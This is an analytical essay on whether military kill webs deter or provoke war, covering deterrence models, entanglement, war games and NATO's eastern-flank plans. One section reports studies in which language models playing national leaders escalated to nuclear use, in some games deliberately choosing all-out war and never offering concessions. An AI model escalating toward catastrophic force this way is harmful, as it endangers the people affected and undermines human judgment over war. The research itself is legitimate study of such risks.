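A simple model shows how a kill web could prevent an attack or fail to. Suppose an attacker gains 100 points from success and loses 30 points by attacking, whether or not the attack succeeds. The points stand for everything the leaders care about, including territory, money and their soldiers' lives. Not attacking is worth zero points.

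value of attacking = chance of success × 100 − 30

| Situation | Chance of success | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| The defender has no kill web | 60% | +30 |
| The kill web works | 25% | −5 |
| The attacker first hits the network's nodes by surprise | 50% | +20 |

The defender has the same network in both of the last two rows, but the network deters the attacker only if it survives the first strike. The attacker breaks even at a 30% chance of success. The network lowers that chance from 60% to 25%, so the attacker needs to undo only five of the 35 percentage points, or a seventh of the protection, to break even. A stronger network that cut the chance to 10% could lose 40% of its protection before the attacker broke even.

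The attacker still gains less against the fragile network (+20) than against no network (+30). Vulnerability alone therefore explains why a network might fail to prevent a war, but not why it would cause one. To show that kill webs make war more likely, critics need to identify another cause, such as fear of the other side's first strike, a shortage of time or a risk of nuclear escalation.

The model also holds the cost of attacking fixed, which understates the case for denial because a kill web destroys vehicles and kills soldiers even in attacks that succeed. If it raised the cost from 30 to 55 points, the surprise strike with its 50% chance would be worth −5, and the attacker would not attack. Cheap unmanned weapons lower the cost. If they cut it to 10 points, an attack with a 25% chance would be worth +15 even against an undamaged network.

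### The fear of being struck first

Staying at peace is worth zero only if the attacker's leaders expect peace to last. In a crisis, they may think there is a 10% chance that the other side will strike first and that they would lose 100 points if it did. Waiting is then worth −10, so an attack worth −5 becomes the better choice. A network that narrowly deters an attack in ordinary times can therefore fail to deter one in a crisis, even if the network is undamaged.

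The defender may also want to fire before it loses its nodes. Suppose the defender loses 10 points in any war and another 100 if the attack succeeds.

- If the defender fires first, the attacker's chance of success stays at 25%, so the expected loss is 35 points.
- If the attacker hits the nodes first, its chance rises to 50%, and the defender's expected loss is 60 points.

The defender should fire first once it puts the risk of an attack above 58% (35/60). If the network could absorb the first blow without getting weaker, the defender would expect to lose 35 points whether it fired first or second, so it would have no reason to hurry. A network that can survive a first strike therefore reduces the pressure on both sides to fire first.

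The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of this mutual fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot. But each may fire in self-defence because he fears that the other will shoot, or that the other fears the same of him.

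Schelling gave peace a value of 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Each side also knows there is some chance that the other will attack without good reason, for example by mistake. A side does better by holding back if it puts that chance below 1 − h. If it can't achieve surprise itself, the limit rises to 1/(1 + h).

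| Value of a successful surprise attack (h) | Limit for a side that can surprise the other | Limit for a side that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 53% |

If surprise brings a nearly decisive victory, a side that can surprise its opponent should strike once it sees more than a 10% risk of an attack. In Schelling's model, a country can therefore benefit from giving up the ability to surprise its opponent, as long as the opponent can see that it has done so.

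Schelling also found that fear does not build up gradually between two rational sides that know these probabilities. If both risks are below the limit, neither side attacks out of fear, and each can work out that the other won't either. If one risk is above it, both attack. Each side's worry feeds the other's when people shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation, or when each side depends on an imperfect warning system and responds to danger by acting on weaker evidence.

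### Many launchers and a few hubs

Supporters of kill webs say that a dispersed network has no single point for an attacker to destroy. Schelling's arithmetic on nuclear missiles shows how much dispersal can help. *The Strategy of Conflict* assumes that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of the defender's, and that the defender needs about 100 of its missiles to survive. If the defender has 200, the attacker must fire about 200. If the defender has 400, the attacker needs about 800. If the defender has 800, the attacker needs about 2,400, twelve times as many as against 200.

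But suppose the 800 launchers all get their targets from three data centres. Fifteen missiles, five at each centre, would destroy all three about 91% of the time. The launchers would survive, but their crews would have only the targets they could find themselves. Ships or aircraft called "tactical clouds" would store and process data near the front. A critique of the kill web on the international-politics blog Duck of Minerva argues that these too would be prime targets, and that adding more of them for safety would make communication harder.

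Storing copies of the data on every launcher would reduce the danger, but radars and satellites would remain vulnerable. A radar has to transmit, and a target with equally good equipment can detect the signal from much farther away than the radar can detect the target. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and Biddle and Oelrich estimate that a weapon to destroy one costs a hundredth or a thousandth as much as the satellite. In their policy brief *Can the United States Command the Commons in East Asia?* (2016), they call survivable long-range sensing both central to area denial and the main limit on its effectiveness. Their solution is to fly radar aircraft behind a belt of mobile air-defence missiles hidden on land. This protects the radars but limits the network's reach to roughly 400 to 600 kilometres from a friendly coast.

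The claim that a kill web has no single point of failure is most convincing for launchers and least convincing for sensors, and Iran's air defences had the same weakness in 2026. To judge its chances, an attacker has to estimate how many radars, relays and data centres must fail before the launchers stop receiving good targets, but it doesn't have to count the launchers.

### Weapons that can reach the other side's bases

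Jervis's distinction between defence and offence is hard to apply to the software and sensors of a kill web, because the same track can guide a shot at an invading column or at one parked in its own barracks. The distinction is easier to apply to the range and position of the weapons. A launcher with a range of 40 kilometres, stationed 20 kilometres behind the border, can hit troops as they cross but can't reach an airfield 200 kilometres inside the neighbour's territory. A launcher with a range of 500 kilometres can hit both.

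In Schelling's terms, a network with only short-range weapons is of little use for a surprise attack. This also benefits its owner, because a neighbour with less to fear has less reason to strike first. Long-range weapons raise the value of a surprise attack, and if both sides have them and both are vulnerable, each has to worry that the other will fire first.

Short-range launchers have to stay near the front, where the enemy can find and hit them more easily. Longer-range launchers can hide in a much larger area, but they can also destroy the attacker's launchers, fuel and bridges before its columns reach the border. The range that helps a network survive can therefore make it more threatening. A defender can reduce the problem by putting long-range weapons on mobile launchers, so that it has less need to fire early, but the neighbour will still count them as a threat to its airfields.

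AirSea Battle, an American plan from the early 2010s, shows how one side's area denial can lead the other to plan an attack. It aimed to keep the western Pacific open to US forces by blinding China's sensors and destroying missile launchers and command posts, some as far as 2,000 kilometres inland. Critics warned that this could lead to nuclear war. Biddle and Oelrich concluded that the plan would probably fail against mobile launchers at any price the United States could sustain, and that most US allies would be reasonably secure without it. If they are right, the United States would lose little by giving up the plan, and China would have one less reason to fear a first strike.

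### When one side's software reacts to the other's

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how a war could start without anyone wanting it. In the paper's scenario, two sides in a severe crisis have swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. The software has to react to signs of an attack in a fraction of a second, since a swarm that waits may be destroyed. One swarm's software mistakes the glint of the sun for a rocket flame, and the swarm evades or fires. The other swarm reacts. Neither side can test in advance how the two swarms will interact, because neither has the other's software.

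The real examples come from markets. In 2011 the pricing programs of two sellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Two simple rules can have this effect. If one program always charges 30% more than its rival and the other always matches the higher price, a $50 book passes a million dollars after 38 rounds, although each rule looks harmless alone. High-speed trading programs also played an essential part in the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange in May 2010, which ended after automatic rules suspended trading.

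No authority can halt two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading, so during the Cold War people on each side had to catch false alarms themselves. American and Soviet warning systems reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, in one case because of sunlight reflected off clouds and in another because of a training tape. The people in charge had between ten minutes and several hours to check, and they found the mistake each time. Altmann and Sauer fear that faster weapons will leave no time for such checks. Michael Horowitz argued in 2019 that fear of losing a war at machine speed could push states to act early or hand more decisions to software.

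Unlike fully autonomous weapons, most kill webs still require a person to approve each attack. That person can break a loop of automated escalation if he has time to check the software's recommendations and a source of information outside the loop. But escalation can also begin before anyone fires. Suppose one side's software recommends moving launchers out of their shelters whenever the opponent switches on more radars, and the opponent's software recommends switching on more radars whenever launchers move. Officers on both sides approve each step as a sensible precaution. After a few rounds, all the launchers are in the open and all the radars are on, which is also what preparations for an attack would look like.

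Jamming strengthens the argument. The *Duck of Minerva* critique predicts that armies will let weapons fire without human approval wherever links are slow or broken, because waiting for a person is then the weakest part of the network.

According to Altmann and Sauer, escalation caused by two sides' software reacting to each other doesn't occur if only one side has autonomous weapons. They still expect such weapons to make planned attacks more tempting, because the weapons put fewer soldiers at risk, can be cheap, and can overwhelm a defence from many directions.

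### Satellites and links shared with nuclear forces

An attacker trying to disable a kill web may have to hit satellites and communication links that also serve the defender's nuclear forces. A satellite that detects missile launches, for example, can warn of both conventional and nuclear missiles. This overlap is called entanglement. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argues that it could lead to a nuclear war that neither side intended, and that American, Russian and Chinese systems are all vulnerable.

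The abstract of *Escalation through Entanglement*, as given in a research index, names three ways this could happen. The first is crisis instability, in which leaders who fear losing control of their nuclear forces consider using them early. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which a country loses an early-warning satellite and concludes that a nuclear attack is coming, when its opponent only wanted to blind its conventional defences. The third is the "damage-limitation window", in which a country thinks it can limit the harm from a nuclear attack only while its satellites and radars still work, and so may feel pressure to act before it loses them. Acton also includes misread cyber espionage among the risks, since a country that finds an intruder in its command network may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to read messages or to disable the system.

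Such attacks may be tempting early in a crisis. *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, by the American research firm NSI, explains that limited or reversible attacks on command systems let a country show, mostly out of public view, that it is willing to take risks, and gain a military advantage for the next stage. In the model, this would be an easy way to turn −5 into +20.

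A war that both sides meant to keep conventional can also escalate. Caitlin Talmadge's 2017 article *Would China Go Nuclear?*, which the Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important works on entanglement, considers an American campaign against China's conventional forces. If strikes on missiles, radars and command posts also wore down China's nuclear forces, its leaders might suspect that the United States was trying to disarm them. They might then consider using nuclear weapons in a limited way while they still could. AirSea Battle would have involved such strikes.

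Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the "use it or lose it" reasoning behind these fears. They also point out that countries have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war, and suggest that such systems may strengthen deterrence. Their objection to the reasoning is serious, because a leader about to lose some nuclear weapons still has a strong reason not to use them, since the opponent can retaliate. The historical record is weaker evidence. Even if twenty attacks on such systems had all ended without nuclear use, the true risk could still be as high as about 14% per attack. Wars between nuclear-armed states, which matter most here, are also rare.

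Entanglement can make an attack on the network less likely, but only if the attacker knows about it. Suppose the surprise strike carries a 1% risk of a nuclear war in which the attacker would lose 5,000 points. That risk subtracts 50 points from the strike's expected value, which falls from +20 to −30, so an attacker who understands the risk will leave the satellite alone. An attacker who thinks the satellite serves only conventional forces will still expect to gain 20 points and will attack. Kroenig and Massa's hope that shared systems deter and Acton's fear that they cause accidents can therefore both be justified, depending on what the attacker knows.

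### An opponent who cannot see the software

Satellite photographs can show how many tanks a country has, but not how well its software matches sensor reports or whether its launchers can use another unit's data. An opponent may therefore underestimate the network and attack. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the network works. It then expects to succeed 42.5% of the time, halfway between 25% and 60%, and values the attack at +12.5, so even a network that works perfectly would not deter it. The opponent would learn that the network works only after the war had begun.

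In the model, an attacker holds back only if it is at least 86% sure that the network will work when the column arrives. Several small doubts can add up to more than the remaining 14%. An opponent who is 90% sure that the network works, and certain that it would survive a first strike, values the attack at −1.5. If the opponent is also only 90% sure about survival, it gives the network an 81% chance of working on the day. The attack is then worth about +1.7. (This assumes that a first strike either destroys the network completely or does nothing.)

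The defender can try to remove these doubts by demonstrating the network, for instance by shooting down a target in a public exercise with data from another unit's radar. But a detailed demonstration also shows the opponent which radars and relays to hit, so it is safer to show the result without revealing how the network achieved it.

Secrecy can also help the defender. If the network works badly but the opponent believes it works well, that belief deters an attack as long as nobody tests the network. The danger is greatest when the defender shares the belief, because its leaders may then refuse a compromise or send troops forward without the protection they expect.

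Promises to be careful are even harder to verify. Schelling noted that a warning system's settings depend partly on how long people will wait to be sure and on the risks they will accept in an emergency. An inspector can count launchers but can't observe how an officer will decide next month. This is one reason Schelling preferred changes the other side can check, such as making forces visibly incapable of a surprise attack.

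### More information and more time

The strongest reply to the pessimists is that a kill web can also prevent a war that would have started by mistake. If a radar reports an attack, a leader with a network can check the report against a satellite and a second radar instead of relying on the first radar alone. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of real attacks, falsely reports an attack on 1% of quiet days, and makes its errors independently of the others.

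| When the network raises the alarm | Real attacks detected | Quiet days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports an attack | 90% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 99% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors do | 81% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors do | 97% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, commanders have to choose between missed attacks and false alarms. Schelling described this trade-off, comparing it to a system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse. A network with three sensors makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single sensor does, but only while the sensors' errors remain independent.

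Schelling also argued that better warning systems don't always make both sides safer. An improvement can change the trade-off so that a country accepts more false alarms in exchange for slightly better detection. Each country's choice is reasonable for itself, but together these choices make a mistaken attack more likely. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its opponent's warning system, since this would make the opponent less likely to attack on a false alarm.

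Information gives leaders more time if it arrives early. A network that detects fuel trucks and field hospitals moving towards a border a week before an attack gives diplomats a week to respond. But a network that detects a missile two minutes before impact and recommends a reply in eight seconds leaves less than two minutes to think. Leaders can also use extra time to prepare a first strike. If both sides can see each other's launchers leaving their shelters, each may feel pressure to hit the other's launchers before they disappear into the woods.

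In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo written after US forces had used such software in Iran, Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt that extra time would be enough. They argue that the software shapes a decision before a person is involved, by choosing which targets and options to present. It might favour aggressive options because they work best militarily, even if their political consequences are terrible. A president with an hour to choose between three kinds of strike may never be shown the option of waiting. Their main evidence for this bias comes from simulated crises, but they identify a weakness in the usual defence of decision-support systems, that a person still makes the final choice.

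### What the two sides assume

Optimists and pessimists often have different networks in mind. Biddle and Oelrich write about missile trucks hidden on land, with a wide stretch of water between two skilled opponents. Altmann and Sauer write about swarms that are close to each other and act without waiting for human decisions. A country could build the first kind of network without the second, so both arguments could be right.

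Theorists disagree about how leaders behave under threat. Kroenig and Massa expect a leader whose nuclear forces are in danger to weigh the consequences and hold back. Acton and Talmadge think that fear and misread warnings could lead to escalation. Schelling's model allows for either outcome, since two well-informed, rational sides can remain at peace even though each knows the other might attack by mistake, while nervous ones can convince themselves to go to war. Which outcome occurs depends partly on how much time a kill web leaves leaders to decide and how good its warnings are.

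Researchers also disagree about the role of the person who approves attacks. The runaway escalation that Altmann and Sauer describe is mainly a danger of autonomous weapons if that person can pause, question the software and ask someone outside the network. But if the software has already narrowed the decision, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue, the danger extends to networks in which people approve every shot.

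## War games and simulated crises

Nobody has yet seen a crisis between nuclear powers in which both sides have kill webs, so researchers stage imaginary crises and watch what the players do. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, lists human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario as the four elements of a war game. More recently, researchers have also used language models as players, because the models can complete hundreds of games in a few hours.

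### Games with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a game to examine whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and everyone had AI and autonomous weapons. The fighting killed people, and after the first deaths it was "a different game", although Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring.

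The report concludes that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. It also predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. For example, if a captain turns his ship away to show restraint, software built to look for threats might register only a change of course. Some players gave their weapons more or less autonomy to show resolve, but an opponent may miss that signal too, because a ship looks the same from outside at any setting.

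This was one game, and the designers had to decide how the machines would react because the future software didn't exist yet. The game shows that experts can get from machine-speed decisions to an unwanted war by plausible steps, but not that real software would take those steps.

In a later game on a crisis in the South China Sea, both sides had large uncrewed forces. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the experts who played it thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. They expected such rules to reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms.

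A Hoover game from autumn 2025 involved something much closer to a kill web. In the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a Chinese military leader alongside political staffers and China specialists in Washington. In the scenario, American and Chinese ships crowded the waters around Taiwan. A Chinese naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire. The hub had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

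Keating's group switched on the hub but required a human order before it could fire. A few days later it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing some of the people on board, and the two countries nearly went to war.

The malfunction was an assumption the designers wrote into the script, so it doesn't show that human approval is useless. The players' choices are better evidence. Every group insisted on human approval, however dangerous the crisis became and despite assurances that the system was reliable. Policy specialists in a conference room apparently don't want to give up that control, but a ship's crew with a missile two minutes away might choose differently.

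Other recent games on Taiwan and the Baltic examined particular weapons or strategies. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council game in which long-range underwater drones helped the American side with surveillance and swarm attacks at chokepoints, but were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at the American nuclear-weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, describes a game that started with a Russian move into a Baltic state. The game examined how to stop a war from escalating and end it on good terms.

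Neither game isolated the effect of the targeting network. That would require playing the same invasion several times and changing only how many sensors can pass targets to how many launchers. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) did something similar on a small scale in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted a commercial board game about combat between American and Russian companies, and looked separately at uncrewed vehicles and at vehicles whose crews had AI to help them see their surroundings. However, the researchers wrote their own estimates of the vehicles' performance into the rules, so the results can be no better than those estimates.

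### Language models as national leaders

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight invented nations choosing actions over 14 turns. In each simulation, copies of the same language model ran all eight. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, names the five models tested: Claude 2 from Anthropic, Llama-2 Chat from Meta, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base from OpenAI. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear attacks.

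*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national-security experts and OpenAI models, including GPT-4, played the same two-move crisis over Taiwan in separate sessions, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models' choices. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

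These models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 in 21 games, with two models leading rival nuclear powers in each. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

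The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level. "Tactical use" means using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and "strategic threat" means threatening to strike the rival's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
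| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. It reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. Gemini deliberately chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

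Much of the coverage reduced these results to one number, 95%. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats the claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". In Payne's paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. Other writers give 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. That could also be right, since the rates in the table imply that at least one side used tactical weapons in 16 or more of the 21 games. Both figures are shares of games, so neither means that models chose a nuclear attack in 95% of their decisions.

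GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may account for some of the difference. A deadline set the turn on which the game would end and a losing position would become final. It did not reduce the model's time to think, so the finding has little bearing on the rushed officer discussed in earlier sections.

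### Why the results vary so much

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected a similar outcome when they had AI players run two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the escalation. But their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

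In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) instead blame the texts from which models learn. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Both explanations could be true, since a model may have learned plenty of escalatory reasoning and use it mainly when it is instructed to win a game.

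A much larger test found very little nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios from Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. On the questions about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

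Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap. Part of the gap comes from the number of turns. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of games. But GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. The rest of the gap probably arises because a model in the game had a rival to beat and earlier moves to react to.

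The rules for winning also affect a game's results. All of Payne's games produced a winner. In the simulations described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining, and nuclear use usually stayed limited.

The language of the question can also change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of a worsening conflict over an invented resource and asked only for the tenth move. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

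### Paths and probabilities

Thomas Schelling, who worked on war games at RAND, observed that nobody can list the things that have not occurred to him. Games are good at revealing such things. Panda and Reddie add that games are valuable for showing how and why players reach their decisions, as well as what they decide.

War games cannot be used to work out the probability of a war. Organisers usually begin with a crisis that is already dangerous, because players would have little to do in a quiet week in the Taiwan Strait. Any malfunction the organisers script occurs in every game, however unlikely it is in reality. League and Dawson say games also give players a strong bias towards action that real life lacks. Players may not want to spend the day waiting, and they know that nobody will die if they attack.

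Small samples add to the uncertainty. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once in 14 appearances, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to about a third, even within Payne's own game. Language models make it easy to run many games, but repeating a game a thousand times only gives a precise measurement of one model under one set of rules. Repetition doesn't remove systematic error, just as more readings didn't correct the misaligned radar described earlier.

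Panda and Reddie think games between models provide data about models but almost none about how people would fight. League and Dawson accept this but think models are still worth studying, because teams of people and AI will probably make more of these decisions in future.

### From national leaders to target lists

Most of these studies have the model act as a president, while a kill web's software ranks targets for an officer. Their rates of nuclear use therefore don't apply to kill webs, and neither does the bluffing in Payne's games. Much of the software in kill webs isn't a language model. A program that matches weapons to targets with a fixed formula normally gives the same answer for the same inputs.

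The findings are more relevant to the language models that now summarise reports and list targets inside systems such as Maven. Their answers may depend on chance. In Jensen and colleagues' test, five runs of the same escalation question all produced the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases some runs chose a nuclear option while others didn't. An officer who asks once would not see this variation. Asking five times and showing any disagreement would help, but agreement doesn't guarantee good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

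Wording could also matter in a headquarters. Adding two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points. The same addition had no significant effect on five of the eight models. Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect, with an average rate of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. But a targeting assistant shouldn't assess the same lorry differently depending on who owns it unless there is a good reason.

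A list of options can also leave out the best answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. Most of these answers proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them. A ranked list of targets is even more restrictive, because every entry is something to attack.

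If League and Dawson are right about goals, their argument raises a concern about all targeting software, because such software always has a goal. The formula for matching weapons to targets minimises the total value of the targets that survive, and it doesn't account for calming a crisis unless someone adds a term for that. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, told Keating that such a system may miss chances to de-escalate without malfunctioning.

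Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute gave Keating an example in which the United States fires a conventionally armed long-range missile at a target in China and the launch fails. The battle-management software then picks a submarine just off the Chinese coast to destroy the target. Kill webs are designed to switch to the next available weapon, but this switch could leave China seconds rather than minutes to decide whether it is under nuclear attack. A war game could give an officer a list of weapons with the submarine at the top and record whether he asks how China would interpret the launch.

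## Plans for NATO's eastern flank and the western Pacific

The United States and its allies are planning denial networks in two regions. In Europe they want to stop a Russian army at the border, and in the western Pacific they want to stop a Chinese fleet from landing troops on Taiwan. In *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026), the American officer who led the work on the European plan says that the "intellectual DNA is largely the same". But the geography is very different, and it affects who would benefit if both sides denied an area to each other.

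### Machines meet the attacker first

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) would cover NATO's border from Finland to Romania. General Christopher Donahue, then the US Army's commander in Europe, presented it in July 2025 as a "line" that would begin in the Baltic states, according to Defense News' *Army Europe chief unveils NATO eastern flank defense plan* (2025). A year later the German tabloid BILD obtained internal documents that name Russia as the adversary and repeatedly call the network a "Kill Web", according to Stanciuc's *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (2026).

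The stated aim is deterrence by denial. NATO used to rely on small forces near the border and the threat of severe punishment after an attack. Blanco (2026), in *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, an article from the US Army's V Corps, says such "tripwire forces" are no longer enough. Rosenberg explains that he expects Russia to seize territory before the allies can agree on a response, then use nuclear threats to keep it, and the war in Ukraine has shown how hard it is to take ground back. In 2022 Russia gathered 150,000 to 190,000 soldiers on Ukraine's borders under the guise of exercises. Rosenberg's planners think Russia could threaten NATO in a similar way within about two years of the end of the fighting in Ukraine.

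Under the plan, an attacker would first enter a zone with almost no NATO soldiers. Ground-based cameras, heat sensors and microphones, along with long-endurance drones, would detect the attacking force. Attack drones and bomber drones would then slow it and break it up, and long-range missiles and drones would destroy what was left. The purpose is to improve the odds for the soldiers behind the zone. For example, if 90,000 attackers faced 30,000 defenders, the machines would have to stop 30,000 attackers to cut the ratio from 3:1 to 2:1.

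The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, summarizing an interview with the German general Thomas Löwin, reports that a person will decide on the use of lethal weapons, but also that some of the systems will be able to open fire by themselves. Brigadier Chris Gent of NATO's Land Command says one remaining hurdle is that NATO members have different rules on whether autonomous sensors may trigger weapons (Ruitenberg, 2026, *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around 'autonomous zone'*).

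Armenpress' *NATO seeks to strengthen eastern border with drones and artificial intelligence* reports that Major Ben Schiff, who is responsible for operations under the programme, considers AI necessary because NATO lacks personnel. The same shortage may also leave too few analysts to check the software.

### Strikes beyond the border

EFDI includes offensive operations as well as defence. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, said in Warsaw in October 2026 that the alliance would block an attack, blunt it if it continued, and then break the enemy's forces and its system for controlling them. According to Mint's *NATO’s Top Commander Lays Out Plan to Thwart a Russian Attack*, a Wall Street Journal report, long-range missiles would hit command posts and air defences in Belarus, near St Petersburg and in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad while the drones fought in the zone. NATO's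 ground forces could then counterattack.

There is a good military reason for this. Rosenberg says Russia has three main area-denial complexes on the eastern flank, which would make it hard for NATO to bring in reinforcements. But he also says the "true deterrent value" lies in being able to manoeuvre and threaten something Russia values, beyond just making an invasion fail. Donahue had said in 2025 that the allies could "take down" Kaliningrad, which is about 75 kilometres wide, faster than ever before. In the deterrence model discussed earlier, a threat like this can give the other side a reason to fire first.

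Grynkewich's plan is meant to limit the risk of escalation by stopping short of destroying the enemy completely. But a Russian commander in Kaliningrad whose radars and telephone lines had just failed could not know where NATO intended to stop.

### A common data layer with national owners

A "data backbone" would connect the countries' sensors and weapons. At a four-day event in Wiesbaden in June 2026, participants compared the existing arrangements to a telephone switchboard, with a separate connection for each pair of systems. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the new network works more like a radio channel, which each system joins once. The difference grows quickly as systems are added, and a hundred systems can need up to 4,950 separate links (100 × 99 / 2) but only a hundred connections to a shared network.

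Each country would store its data in its own cloud and decide what to share. Ziarul de Gardă's *NATO va lansa un sistem unificat de supraveghere* ("NATO will launch a unified surveillance system"), which relays the BILD documents, says instead that the data will be available to all allies in real time. Both can be true if governments agree in advance which data to release automatically. Otherwise, national control delays warnings. A drone flying at 50 metres a second needs 400 seconds to reach a border 20 kilometres away. If an officer takes five minutes to release its track, the neighbouring country's crew gets 100 seconds' warning.

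NATO had already bought Palantir's Maven Smart System to share and analyse data when Donahue presented the plan. *How the US Army, NATO are creating a new Eastern Flank Deterrence* (Military Times, 2025) reported that by October 2025 V Corps and its partners were using it in an exercise with Polish forces. Maven is only one part of the network. The Army says that anyone can connect to the backbone's open architecture, and ASDNews (2025) described a demonstration called Digital Shield 1.0 by Anduril, another American company. Anduril planned to add automated data fusion in later versions.

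### What the allies had shown by December 2026

At the LandEuro conference in Wiesbaden on 3 December 2026, Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting US Army commander in Europe, promised "one kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*). His main example was a trial in Romania. Digi24's *Soluția de apărare a României care l-a impresionat pe șeful armatei SUA* ("The Romanian defence solution that impressed the head of the US Army in Europe") reports his claim that Romanian forces joined three radars from three manufacturers into one national air picture in four days, without modifying the radars.

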